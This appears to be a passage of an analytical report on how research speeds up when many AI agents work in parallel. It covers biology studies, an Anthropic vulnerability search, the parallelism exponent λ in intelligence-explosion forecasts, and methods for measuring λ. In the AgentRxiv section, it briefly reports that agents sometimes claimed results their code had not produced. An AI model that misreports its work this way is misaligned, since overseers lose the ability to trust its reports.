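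The six hours cover only the reading of the trials. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that cataloguing and analysing the trials took less than a week. If the whole job took six days (144 hours), and a lone agent would also have needed 138 hours for everything except the reading, the speed-up for the whole job would be about 14-fold.

The agents found that drugs aimed at genes active mainly in particular cell types were 40 percent more likely to advance from phase 1 to phase 2 trials and 48 percent more likely to reach the market. These drugs also had a 32 percent lower rate of adverse events. These are correlations in past trials. The project's website, Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, describes the system's analyses as hypotheses that need further testing.

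### One gene per agent

OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, from October 2026, presents a similar study with Scripps Research and the biotechnology company PerturbAI. The data came from an atlas described in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues, 2026). The atlas records how more than 7.7 million mouse brain cells responded to the loss of 1,947 disease-associated genes.

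Each agent took one gene, examined how cells reacted to its disruption and searched the literature for possible explanations. The researchers then combined the reports into a "reasoning atlas" that links genes, cell changes and published work. The analysis and combination took 32 minutes in total. IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* reports nearly 2,000 agents, which is consistent with one per gene. It also notes that the company's figure for human researchers, months to a year, is an estimate and not the result of a controlled test.

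That estimate assumes people would work through the genes one after another, so it combines each agent's speed with the gain from running many at once. To calculate the speed-up from parallel work alone, we need to know how long one agent would take to do all the genes. If the average agent worked for ten minutes, one agent would have needed about 325 hours, and the speed-up would be about 600.

The study compared the quality of the reports. On the largest workload, the distributed agents cited more than 700 references and a single agent cited 11, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. An agent that has to cover a large set of genes in one report can't look far into any of them. If the same agent took the genes one at a time and cleared its context after each, it would presumably write much the same reports as the group, only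 later. The difference in references therefore probably comes from dividing the question, while running the parts simultaneously mainly saves time.

Biologists also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026), they preferred the distributed agents' report in 75 percent of the reviews and the single agent's in 16.7 percent, with 8.3 percent ties. These percentages would fit three reviews per pair, with 45 reviews favoring the distributed agents, 10 favoring the single agent and 5 ties. The preference is clear, but it does not measure accuracy, because a report with more references can look better supported even if its explanation is wrong. The paper is a preprint that had not passed peer review, and nobody had tested its hypotheses in the laboratory.

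### Four conditions for easy division

Both projects had many separate items, such as trials or genes. Every agent answered the same fixed question about its item, no agent needed another's answer, and combining the answers took little work. Most of the usual losses hardly arise under these conditions. Assigning each item once prevents duplicated work, agents that write separate records don't make conflicting edits, and a mistake about one trial stays in that trial's record. The compiler project's independent failing tests and the financial tasks in Google's comparison nearly met these conditions, and groups of agents did well on both.

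Agents that share a question also need to be given the same method. In *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, 30 agents each planned a reanalysis of the same published study of gene activity in bacteria. They proposed 18 different workflows, and 29 of the 30 plans differed from the published one. There were still 11 different designs when counting only the five steps that could change the result. The agents came from three companies' products, so copies of one model might vary less. But if each of Stanford's agents had used its own definition of a successful trial, the records would not have been comparable. Someone has to settle such definitions before the agents start, and adding agents does little to speed that up.

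Combining agents' answers is easy when the result is a table or an average, but some discoveries depend on comparing two items. One of the leads in OpenAI's study concerns Tsc1 and Tsc2, two genes that work together to regulate cell growth. In some neurons of the cerebellum, disrupting Tsc2 changed the activity of several genes involved in communication between neurons, while disrupting Tsc1 had less effect. A report on either gene alone would not reveal the difference. Biologists already had a reason to compare these two, but a search for unknown relationships would have to cover about 1.9 million pairs. Agents could also divide up the pairs, but there are 973 times as many pairs as genes.

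Some tasks look independent even though the result of one should influence the choice of the next. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026) tested this in 800 replicated experiments, in which an agent looked for changes to cells that produce visible effects. An agent that revised its hypotheses after seeing earlier results made 53.4 percent more discoveries than one that relied only on the model's existing knowledge. A laboratory that ran all its experiments at once would finish sooner but lose this feedback.

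### A search with and without coordination

If agents don't need each other's results, talking to each other could waste tokens. Anthropic compared communicating agents with independent ones in a search for security vulnerabilities in open-source software. The 45 communicating agents had identical instructions and shared a forum. They chose where to search among 15 projects and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. The independent agents searched sections of code that the researchers assigned them. The results below are for Claude Mythos Preview, and the rates are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

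| Group | Vulnerabilities | Tokens | Vulnerabilities per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agents, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Coordinating agents, core directories only | about 133 | 27 million | 4.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The independent agents were told to search only the core directories of each project. The coordinating agents could search wherever they expected to find vulnerabilities most easily, and roughly half of their findings were outside those directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability when counting only vulnerabilities in the core directories.

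The coordinating agents found nearly 13 times as many vulnerabilities, but they used about 4.2 times as many tokens, and searching more widely doubled their total. That leaves a factor of about 1.5, which could come from coordination, chance or the rounding in "roughly half". This factor may understate the benefit of coordination, because the 27 million tokens include those spent outside the core directories. Still, most of the advantage came from a larger budget and a wider search, which a developer could also give to independent agents.

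Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of findings. The coordinating agents therefore missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers caught in each round and m is the number caught in both. With 133 and 21 findings in the core directories and 12 in common, N is about 230, whereas the two searches together found 142. The formula assumes that every vulnerability is equally easy to find. In practice, both groups ran the same model and probably found the easiest ones first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

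Many vulnerabilities therefore probably remained, as the coordinating agents' roughly constant rate of discovery also suggests. But the two groups already overlapped substantially in the core directories, where the coordinating agents also found 12 of the independent agents' 21 vulnerabilities. Duplication would waste even more effort in a search with few vulnerabilities left to find.

Anthropic expects coordination to become more valuable, because the agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of search. Its comparison doesn't separate the benefit of these tools from the benefit of choosing where to look.

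### How much AI research divides this way

Several common tasks in AI research meet most of the four conditions.

| Task | One item | Combining the answers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter sweep | A training run with one group of settings | Keep the settings with the best score | Experiment compute |
| Data labelling | A document or a model's answer | Put the labels in one file | Errors that all copies share |
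| Literature search | A paper | Build a table of findings | Judging which findings matter |

A hyperparameter sweep trains the same model with many different settings, such as learning rates, to see which work best. A sweep of 200 two-hour runs takes two hours on 200 machines and 400 hours on one machine, however many agents are available. An ordinary script can start the runs, so thousands of agents would add little. Running them all at once also gives up feedback, because a researcher who saw the first 20 results might skip most of the other 180.

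Agents contribute more when each item requires reading and judgement, as with the clinical trials. They could label training data, extract results from thousands of papers or examine the logs of failed experiments. In each case, someone first has to write a question that every agent will interpret the same way.

Choosing the next large training run meets none of the conditions. It is a single decision about data, model design and cost, which all affect one another. Results from small models may not hold at full scale, and the developer may have enough processors for only one run. The choice of the following run depends on the outcome of this one, which can take months. A thousand agents could gather evidence for the decision, but a thousand recommendations from copies of one model would add little to the first few, because the copies make many of the same errors.

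Most projects combine work that can be divided among agents with work that can't, so Amdahl's law limits their speed-up. Suppose one agent would need 100 days for a project, and 80 of those days are divisible. A group that does the divisible part 306 times as fast finishes it in about six hours, but the other 20 days remain, so the whole project goes 4.9 times as fast. The biology projects show how fast the divisible part can go, but not how large that part is in AI research.

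### Whether people can use the output

None of the three studies measured how long people would need to check and use the agents' output. After a 32-minute analysis, a biologist who spent 15 minutes on each of 1,947 gene reports would need about 12 working weeks to read them all.

Stanford's trial records are easier to use because the analysis reduces them to a few percentages. People can judge the records' quality by checking a random sample. If 5 percent contain errors, a sample of 400 would estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. Scattered errors would probably weaken the correlations without creating false ones. A misreading that all the agents share could bias the result, so the people checking the sample should use the original documents instead of asking another copy of the agent.

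When each result is a separate lead, checking a sample isn't enough. Another lead from OpenAI's study links DCTN1, a gene associated with a rare neurodegenerative disease, to cholesterol production. Testing it will require laboratory experiments, as will testing most of the others. The vulnerabilities also need individual attention because the software's maintainers have to repair each one.

Stanford's system has produced one encouraging match with later work. Using only information available before January 2025, it proposed a lung cancer treatment that would attach a toxic drug to an antibody against the protein B7-H3. Business Today reports that a pharmaceutical company independently developed the same broad strategy several months later, and that the US drug regulator gave the treatment breakthrough status. One match isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and the Stanford team plans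 to test other targets in the laboratory to learn how many of the system's predictions hold up.

If a laboratory can test only 20 leads a year, producing 2,000 in half an hour helps only if the best 20 are better than those the scientists would have chosen anyway. Someone must also pick out those 20 by comparing leads with each other, which is harder to divide among agents than writing the reports.

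## The parallelism penalty in models of research output

Forecasts of AI progress rarely model duplicated experiments, merge conflicts or unread messages separately. Most represent these losses, along with serial depth, by a single number, the parallelism exponent λ. It determines how much research speeds up with more researchers, whether they are people or copies of a model.

### The research production equation

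The exponent comes from a standard equation in growth economics:

(dA/dt)/A = c · N^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI research, it often means how much research a fixed set of processors can do with current software.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves, so the left side is a proportional growth rate, such as 5 percent a year.
- N is the number of researchers, adjusted for ability.
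- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. It has nothing to do with the β in the universal scalability law.
- λ is the parallelism exponent, and c is a constant.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, credits this model to the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995.

The two exponents describe two kinds of diminishing returns. β describes what economists call "fishing out", in which researchers use up the easy ideas over time. If β is 0.5 and technology has improved fourfold, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate they did before. λ describes "stepping on toes", in which many people searching for ideas at once get in each other's way.

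If the number of researchers stays constant, the time they need to reach a given level of technology is proportional to 1/N^λ. The speed-up from using N researchers instead of one is therefore N^λ:

| Researchers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 178 | 16 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 251 | 16 |

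Small differences in λ matter a great deal in large groups. To make research ten times as fast, a laboratory needs about 22 times as many researchers at λ = 0.75, 316 times as many at 0.4 and 100,000 times as many at 0.2.

### When progress accelerates itself

As software gets more efficient, the same processors can run more copies of a model. Suppose that copies do all the research and that their number grows in proportion to the level of technology, so N = kA. Substituting this into the equation gives

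(dA/dt)/A = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent on A is positive, and every improvement raises the growth rate. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes 84 percent as long as the one before. If λ equals β, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is less than β, growth slows because the extra copies can't make up for the rising difficulty of finding ideas. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the one before.

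People who apply this test usually don't need to know λ itself. When technology grows at a constant rate, N^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β, so λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. Both growth rates can be estimated from past data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this method. It estimates that the efficiency of language models has doubled about every six months and concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put λ/β above 1.

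Chan and colleagues call the ratio the returns to research effort, r, and report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back. They add that the result relies on limited data and stylised assumptions.

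The ratio alone is not enough to forecast the speed, however. An r of 2 could mean that λ is 1 and β is 0.5, or that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2. Progress accelerates in both cases. But if a laboratory suddenly had 1,000 times as many researchers, its research would go 1,000 times as fast in the first case and only 16 times as fast in the second. After that, each doubling would take 71 percent as long as the last in the first case and 87 percent in the second.

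The ratio also comes from data on human researchers. Tadepalli estimates the returns from more efficient software at 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. λ is a factor in this estimate, so if it were 10 percent lower for copies than for people, the estimate would fall to 0.96. λ is also a factor in his model's second condition, which concerns how quickly AI learns to do more kinds of research task. Progress accelerated without more processors or people in 49 percent of his simulations.

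The simple condition λ > β also assumes that research effort grows one for one with technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) drops this assumption and multiplies the ratio λ/β by two quantities: the percentage by which AI capabilities rise when technology improves by 1 percent, and the percentage by which research effort rises when capabilities rise by 1 percent. If their product were 0.5, λ would have to be more than twice β. The paper lists the response of research effort to capabilities among its unknown parameters.

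A shortfall in software research alone might not prevent acceleration either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors whose research helps the others, and in which higher output funds more research. Acceleration in the model depends on whether all these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

### Where 0.75 comes from

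*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75, which it calls a conservative estimate. At that value, a hundredfold increase in research effort makes research about 30 times as fast. The paper supports this value by citing Bloom and colleagues, who used 0.75 in their study of whether ideas are getting harder to find, and Jones and Williams, who provided some evidence that λ is above 0.5.

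This is weak support because Bloom and colleagues assumed the value, and their data on the whole economy from 1930 to 2015 fit other values about as well. With λ = 1, they estimate β at 3.1. With λ = 0.75, the estimate falls to 2.4, because part of the decline in research productivity is then attributed to crowding instead of to ideas getting harder to find. The ratio λ/β hardly changes. If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, both pairs of values predict that technology will grow by about 1.3 percent a year. Data from decades of steady growth in researchers and technology therefore can't distinguish the two pairs, although they predict very different effects from a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers.

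A lower λ would weaken the paper's main forecast that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. In the paper's conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. At λ = 0.75, this yields more than 300 years of progress at past rates. Repeating the calculation with λ/β fixed at its historical value gives a little under 200 years at λ = 0.4, which is still more than the forecast requires. At λ = 0.2 it gives about 60 years, which falls short of a century even before allowing for slow physical experiments.

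### The case for 0.4 and the objection to it

Some people who model AI progress prefer lower values. In one informal exchange, a forecaster gave 0.4 as a median but conceded there was little evidence for estimating it. The forecaster mentioned 0.2 only as a value that someone else thought had some support.

The objection was that 0.4 makes 1,000 researchers of average skill equivalent to one such researcher working 16 times as fast. That is hard to believe of a leading AI company's research staff. At 0.2, one average researcher working four times as fast would match the 1,000.

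The objection is much weaker for smaller changes in group size. At λ = 0.4, 1,000 researchers are equivalent to 100 who work 2.5 times as fast, which the objector thought fairly reasonable. The objector's median estimate of λ for the changes most likely to matter was about 0.55, which makes 1,000 researchers equivalent to one working 45 times as fast.

This suggests that λ may be high in small groups and lower in large ones. The first few researchers bring skills and ideas that the others lack, and the thousandth brings fewer. If so, a value that is right for growth from 100 to 1,000 people will give absurd results when extended down to a single person, and could be too high for growth from 1,000 to a million.

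The two sides may also have meant different things by λ. The objector was asking how much better it is to have one fast researcher than many slow ones. The person who proposed 0.4 may have included shortages of experiment compute. A laboratory with ten times as many researchers but the same number of processors for experiments would gain less than one with ten times as many of both. Including this shortage lowers λ even if the researchers coordinate equally well, so a forecaster who also applied a separate limit on compute would count the same loss twice.

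None of these values comes from data on how AI research speeds up with more researchers. Trammell writes that the parallelisability of research has "barely been studied". The economy-wide evidence covers a narrow range of researcher numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the effective number of researchers in the world grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020. Forecasts for AI apply the same exponent to increases of a thousandfold or more.

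### One exponent for different kinds of loss

A constant λ means that every tenfold increase in researchers multiplies research speed by the same factor. Only some of the losses in groups of agents behave like this. The table compares three of the earlier worked examples by their local exponent, the percentage by which speed rises when the number of agents rises by 1 percent. The examples are agents that choose among ideas with a steep common ranking, a project with 5 percent serial work, and a group under the universal scalability law whose output peaks at 31 agents. The exponent for the first example assumes that research speed is proportional to the number of distinct ideas tried.

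| Source of the loss | Local exponent at 10 agents | At 100 agents | At 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication under a steep common ranking | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Serial depth (5% serial work) | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Waiting and keeping consistent | 0.55 | −0.57 | −0.95 |

With ten agents, the three exponents are close, and a single number such as 0.6 would describe any of them quite well. With a thousand agents, 0.6 would be far too high for serial depth, and it would have the wrong sign for the group that spends its time staying consistent, since adding agents slows that group down.

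Only duplication produces a roughly constant λ, and even that depends on how the ideas are ranked. If all ideas are equally attractive and their number grows with the group, the agents lose a fixed share of their effort and λ is 1. A measured λ therefore describes a mixture of losses over one range of group sizes. The mixture changes if a developer doubles the group or gives every agent a different starting direction, since different starting directions reduce duplication but don't shorten a training run.

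### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Trammell objects to any constant λ, in his July 2026 report and in the paper behind it, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, because however small λ is, the equation allows research to go as fast as one likes if enough researchers join. He gives the example of doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. If 1,000 engineers could do this in a year, the equation with λ = 0.75 implies that about two billion engineers could do it in ten minutes. But no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do it that fast, since they would have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

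AI research has the same problem even though it takes place on computers. Researchers cannot test every possible model at once and keep the best. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters could have 2 to the power of 10 trillion different sets of weights. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better when they have seen earlier results.

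He therefore adds what he calls parallelisation technology, meaning whatever allows people or agents to divide work, do it at the same time and put the results together. Examples are a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to a factory at once, and the software that coordinates a team of agents. The effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them. In the notation above, this can be written as

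E = min(N, P)

where P is the number of researchers that current methods can usefully employ at the same time, and E replaces N in the equation. If P is 10,000, a laboratory that goes from 10,000 agents to a million gains nothing until it finds better ways to organise them. With a constant λ of 0.75 and no ceiling, its research would go 32 times as fast.

Whether progress accelerates then depends on how quickly P rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, all of which assume that progress would accelerate if there were no ceiling:

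1. Parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research input grows. The ceiling never gets in the way, and the conventional result holds.
2. It improves more slowly than research input but still outpaces the advancing frontier of technology. Progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

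As a numerical example, suppose that in a simplified version of the model λ is 0.75, β is 0.5, the number of copies doubles whenever technology doubles, and the ceiling already limits research in the second and third cases.

| Case | Rise in P when technology doubles | Change in the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | +19% |
| 2 | 74% | +7% |
| 3 | 59% | 0% |

In this version, P has to rise by 59 percent to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If it rose by less, growth would slow, no matter how many copies the developer could run.

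Trammell thinks parallelisation technology has usually improved fast enough for the supply of researchers to be the tighter limit. If he is right, the ceiling has seldom affected research, so past growth rates provide little evidence about which case applies. In his model, the usual comparison of growth rates can still rule out an explosion if software has improved more slowly than research input has grown, but it can no longer establish that one will happen.

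*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes another model in which λ falls, which it credits to Trammell. In this model, research speed grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because a growing workforce does the most parallelisable tasks first and then has fewer tasks left that can be done in parallel. The local value of λ starts at 0.75 and then declines. A thousandfold increase in researchers makes research about 6 times as fast, compared with 178 times if λ stayed at 0.75. A ten-million-fold increase makes it 13 times as fast, compared with 178,000 times. Neither comparison accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The paper concedes that once this is included, its case for a century of progress in a decade no longer seems clear.

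The strict minimum in Trammell's model is probably too abrupt. If P is 10,000, the 10,000th researcher still speeds research up slightly and the 10,001st adds nothing, whereas the gains from adding agents have mostly faded gradually in the groups tested so far. The logarithmic version looks more realistic in this respect. The main uncertainty is where the ceiling lies and how fast it rises, and there is almost no evidence about either. If P for AI research were already in the millions, the ceiling might not matter for years. Agents could also work on raising P, as they can on any other research problem.

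Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, but he claims that the usual evidence for one is incomplete, particularly as a guide to when it would happen.

Tadepalli criticises the standard equation on different grounds. The equation adds up researchers in units of ability, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It likewise treats enough copies of a weak model as a substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli instead models separately how many copies a developer can run and which tasks those copies can do at all. Better coordination would not remove the limit on what each copy can do.

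### Why copies may have a different λ from people

Every value of λ proposed from historical data describes human researchers, and the value for copies of a model could be higher or lower. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, attribute about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect to a decline in average ability as the profession grows, because the most able people go into research first. Copies of one model all have the same ability. If that halved the penalty at λ = 0.75, λ would be about 0.88, and 1,000 copies would be 420 times as fast as one instead of 178.

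Copies also save the time people spend training newcomers. Trammell adds that models, unlike people, will presumably not leave a laboratory to found a competitor. This could reduce duplicated research across the industry, since rival companies often keep their results from each other.

However, copies have more similar ideas and make more similar mistakes than people do. Trammell considers this lack of diversity a severe limitation for now, but he expects further training will eventually make groups of copies more diverse than groups of people.

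Faster thinking can lower λ too. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days: 80 days of thinking and coding that could be shared with others, and 20 days of training runs that must happen in order. By Amdahl's law, adding people can make the project at most 5 times as fast. An agent that thinks and codes ten times as fast as the person would need 28 days, 8 for the thinking and coding and 20 for the training runs. Adding copies of this agent can't reduce the total below 20 days, so they can make the project at most 1.4 times as fast as one agent would. The copies would have a much lower λ than the people, even though a single agent would finish the project 3.6 times as fast as one person.

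Automated research can therefore still be fast if λ is low for copies, but much of the gain has to come from better or faster agents. Forecasters also can't assume that a λ estimated for people holds for a million copies.

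## Estimating the parallelism penalty from multi-agent experiments

Proposed values of λ range from 0.2 to 0.75 or higher, and the history of human research isn't enough to determine which is right. With AI agents, a developer can measure λ directly by running the same research project many times with different numbers of copies. None of the experiments so far was designed to measure λ, but a few include enough data to calculate a rough value.

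### Time to a fixed target

The measurement takes four steps:

1. Choose a research problem that software can score, such as making a language model train faster, and save a starting version of the code.
2. Set a target score before the first run. One agent must be able to reach it, but not so quickly that a group has nothing to divide.
3. Run groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more agents from the same starting version, and repeat each group size several times.
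4. Record how long each group takes to reach the target, and test the winning result again to confirm it.

The formula for λ follows from the production equation, (dA/dt)/A = c · N^λ · A^(−β). If the number of agents stays at n, integrating from the starting level A₀ to the target A₁ gives the time the group needs:

T(n) = (A₁^β − A₀^β) / (β · c · n^λ)

Time to target therefore falls as n^(−λ). The rising difficulty of finding ideas, β, affects how long the project takes, but it lengthens or shortens the work of one agent and of a group by the same factor. Dividing T(1) by T(n) cancels everything except n^λ, so

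λ = ln(T(1)/T(n)) / ln n

If β is zero, the numerator divided by β becomes ln(A₁/A₀), which cancels in the same way.

Suppose one agent needs 40 hours to reach the target and eight agents need 10. The speed-up is 4, and λ is ln 4 / ln 8, or about 0.67. λ would be 1 if the eight agents needed 5 hours and 0 if they needed 40. If a single λ describes the results for several group sizes, a graph of ln T against ln n should be a straight line with slope −λ.

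Repeats matter because the same group can take very different times from one run to the next. If s is the standard deviation of ln T and each group size has R runs, the standard error of λ is s√(2/R) / ln n. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), in which agents planned the movements of robots, reports times with a standard deviation of about 30 percent of the mean. If research times vary as much, comparing one run of eight agents with one run of a single agent gives λ with a 95 percent margin of error of about ±0.4. Ten runs of each reduce this to about ±0.13. Research times probably vary more than planning times, so these margins are probably too narrow.

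Some runs will never reach the target. Leaving them out makes the agents look faster than they are, and makes λ too low if lone agents fail more often than groups. Comparing median times over all runs, including the failed ones, avoids this problem as long as more than half the runs at each group size succeed.

### Why final scores mislead

Most studies give every group the same amount of time and compare the final scores. Trammell similarly suggests giving larger and larger populations of agents one research problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period. He also warns that an experiment must separate the diminishing returns to parallel effort from those caused by rising difficulty. A fixed period mixes the two, because the larger group gets further and so spends more time on the harder improvements.

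Treating the ratio of doublings in a fixed time as the speed-up can make the estimate of λ much too low. Suppose λ is 0.75, β is 1, and one agent doubles a program's efficiency in a day, from 1 to 2. When β is 1, equal effort adds equal amounts of efficiency, so eight agents add 8^0.75, or 4.76, and finish the day at 5.76. That is 2.53 doublings, compared with one for the single agent. Using 2.53 as the speed-up would give a λ of 0.45. Measuring the time to the first doubling gives the correct λ, because the eight agents take 5.04 hours and ln(24/5.04) / ln 8 is 0.75.

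Another problem is that when scores have a maximum, two groups that both reach it get equal final scores, even if one got there in a tenth of the time.

Final scores mislead most when agents make independent attempts and keep the best. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and scores are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 point. The expected best of n attempts is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58. After ten hours, one agent has an expected best of 2.9 points from 10 attempts, while ten agents have an expected best of 5.2 from 100 attempts. Ten times as many attempts raise the expected best score by a factor of 1.8, which looks like a λ of 0.25.

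The same ten agents reach a fixed target almost ten times as fast as one agent. If the target is 6.9 points, one attempt in a thousand reaches it. One agent needs 1,000 hours on average and ten agents need about 100, so λ is 1.

When scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of n scores rises even more slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n). *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain results on 12 tasks, including writing formal proofs and programs for graphics processors. Each agent had 12 hours, and only the best result was kept. Twenty independent agents achieved 60 to 94 percent of the gain that about 100 would bring. These results give a good idea of how much the last 80 agents would raise the score, but almost no information about how much sooner 100 agents would reach a given score.

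### Separating the agents from their processors

If each new agent in an experiment comes with its own processors, the experiment measures the combined effect of adding agents and processors. Researchers have to vary the two separately to find out what the agents contribute. The invented times below show how the arms of such an experiment would work.

| Arm | Agents | Sets of experiment processors | Hours to target |
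|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| More processors only | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Independent agents | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Communicating agents | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Communicating agents, fixed compute | 8 | 1 | 32 |

Eight communicating agents with eight sets of processors are four times as fast as the baseline, so λ is 0.67. But a lone agent with all eight sets is twice as fast as the baseline, so the seven additional agents only double its speed. When the eight agents share one set, they take 32 hours, and λ falls to 0.11. The lower value suits a model that multiplies the number of copies while experiment compute stays fixed, and the higher value suits one that already limits compute separately.

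The difference between 16 and 10 hours is the net value of communication. The time for the independent agents ends when the first of them reaches the target.

The lone agent needs a long time limit. If λ is 1, it takes eight times as long as the group of eight, so an experiment that stops both after the same number of hours may end before T(1) can be measured. The lone agent also has to use the extra time well. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a single agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve, while a team of two raised the average by 5.4 points in six hours. One agent would thus have needed more than twice as long as two to reach the same score, which puts λ above 1.

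A λ above 1 usually means the single-agent baseline is weak. In principle, one agent can match a group of n by working n times as long, taking each member's turn in a separate session and keeping the same shared notes. If it needs longer than that, its performance has probably declined over long sessions, as happened to the lone agents that gained from clearing their contexts. Giving an agent more hours may not help by itself. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 135 research submissions from nine agents and found no evidence that longer runs produced better ones, although it did not assign the run lengths experimentally. The lone agent should therefore get fresh sessions and a record of its results, just as the members of a group do.

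Replaying a group's work in sequence can't replace running a lone agent on the same task. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, six agents took 656 seconds in parallel, and their individual times added up to 1,632 seconds. The ratio of 2.49 would give a λ of 0.51. But the ratio mainly measures how evenly the work was spread, and the total includes any work the agents did only because they were in a group, which a lone agent would have skipped.

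### Three laboratories sharing their papers

None of the studies below reports λ, so the values here are estimates calculated for this report from published times or from scores at known times.

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes a server where automated laboratories post papers and read each other's work. Each laboratory is a small group of agents that reviews the literature, runs experiments and writes a paper. The laboratories' task was to find prompting methods that would raise the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small language model, on 500 mathematics problems. Without any special method, the model's accuracy was 70.2 percent.

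One laboratory wrote 40 papers, and its best method reached 78.2 percent accuracy, a gain of 8.0 points over the starting accuracy. Three laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers, and their best method reached 79.8 percent, a gain of 9.6 points. The second gain is 1.2 times the first. If that ratio were a speed-up, λ would be only 0.17.

The same experiment appears to show no parallelism penalty when measured by time to target, although the other measure suggests a severe one. The three laboratories reached 76.2 percent after seven papers, and the single laboratory reached it after 23. If both counts are per laboratory, average writing times imply about 9.5 hours for the three and 29 hours for the one. The speed-up is then 3.05 and λ is about 1.0.

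Even the better measure is weak evidence. The parallel laboratories happened to reach the 76.2 percent target early, and choosing a target after seeing the results favours the group that did well. The paper reports the time to reach that target for only one single-laboratory run. Three other single-laboratory runs finished at an average of 77.4 percent, but without their times to the target they don't help to estimate λ. With 30 percent variation between runs, one comparison of three laboratories with one would leave λ uncertain by about 0.8 in either direction.

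The final scores are noisy too. They differ by 1.6 points, which is eight problems out of 500, and picking the best of 120 papers gives more chances for a lucky score than picking the best of 40. The hours also leave out the time people spent checking code and output by hand before accepting a score, which they did because agents sometimes reported results that their code had not produced. If checking took the same time per paper, three laboratories would have needed three times as many checkers to keep up their speed.

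In a further run, Schmidgall and Moor removed a single laboratory's access to its own previous work. It made little progress after about ten papers and stayed below 74 percent. This suggests that laboratories unable to build on any earlier papers might never have reached the 76.2 percent target, however many were running.

### Eight agents with eight robots

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the proper method because it fixed a target and varied the number of agents, using fleets of one, four and eight. The coding agents improved the programs that control two-armed robots. Each agent had its own robot and processors, and the agents shared successful changes through git.

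| Task | One agent and robot | Eight agents and robots | λ (own estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block to a goal | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 0.44 |
| Inserting pins into 4 mm holes | more than 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | at least 0.39 |

The times are approximate, and if the block-pushing times are correct to the nearest hour, rounding alone allows any λ from 0.28 to 0.62. The estimates from the two tasks agree fairly well, but the tasks share the same software and robots, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate studies would give.

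Xiao and colleagues also found that as the fleet grew, each robot spent a smaller share of its time running experiments, because the agents spent more time summarising each other's work. Token use grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. Both changes are signs of coordination overhead and suggest that λ would be lower for a larger fleet, though the published times for one and eight robots aren't enough to tell whether it had already begun to fall.

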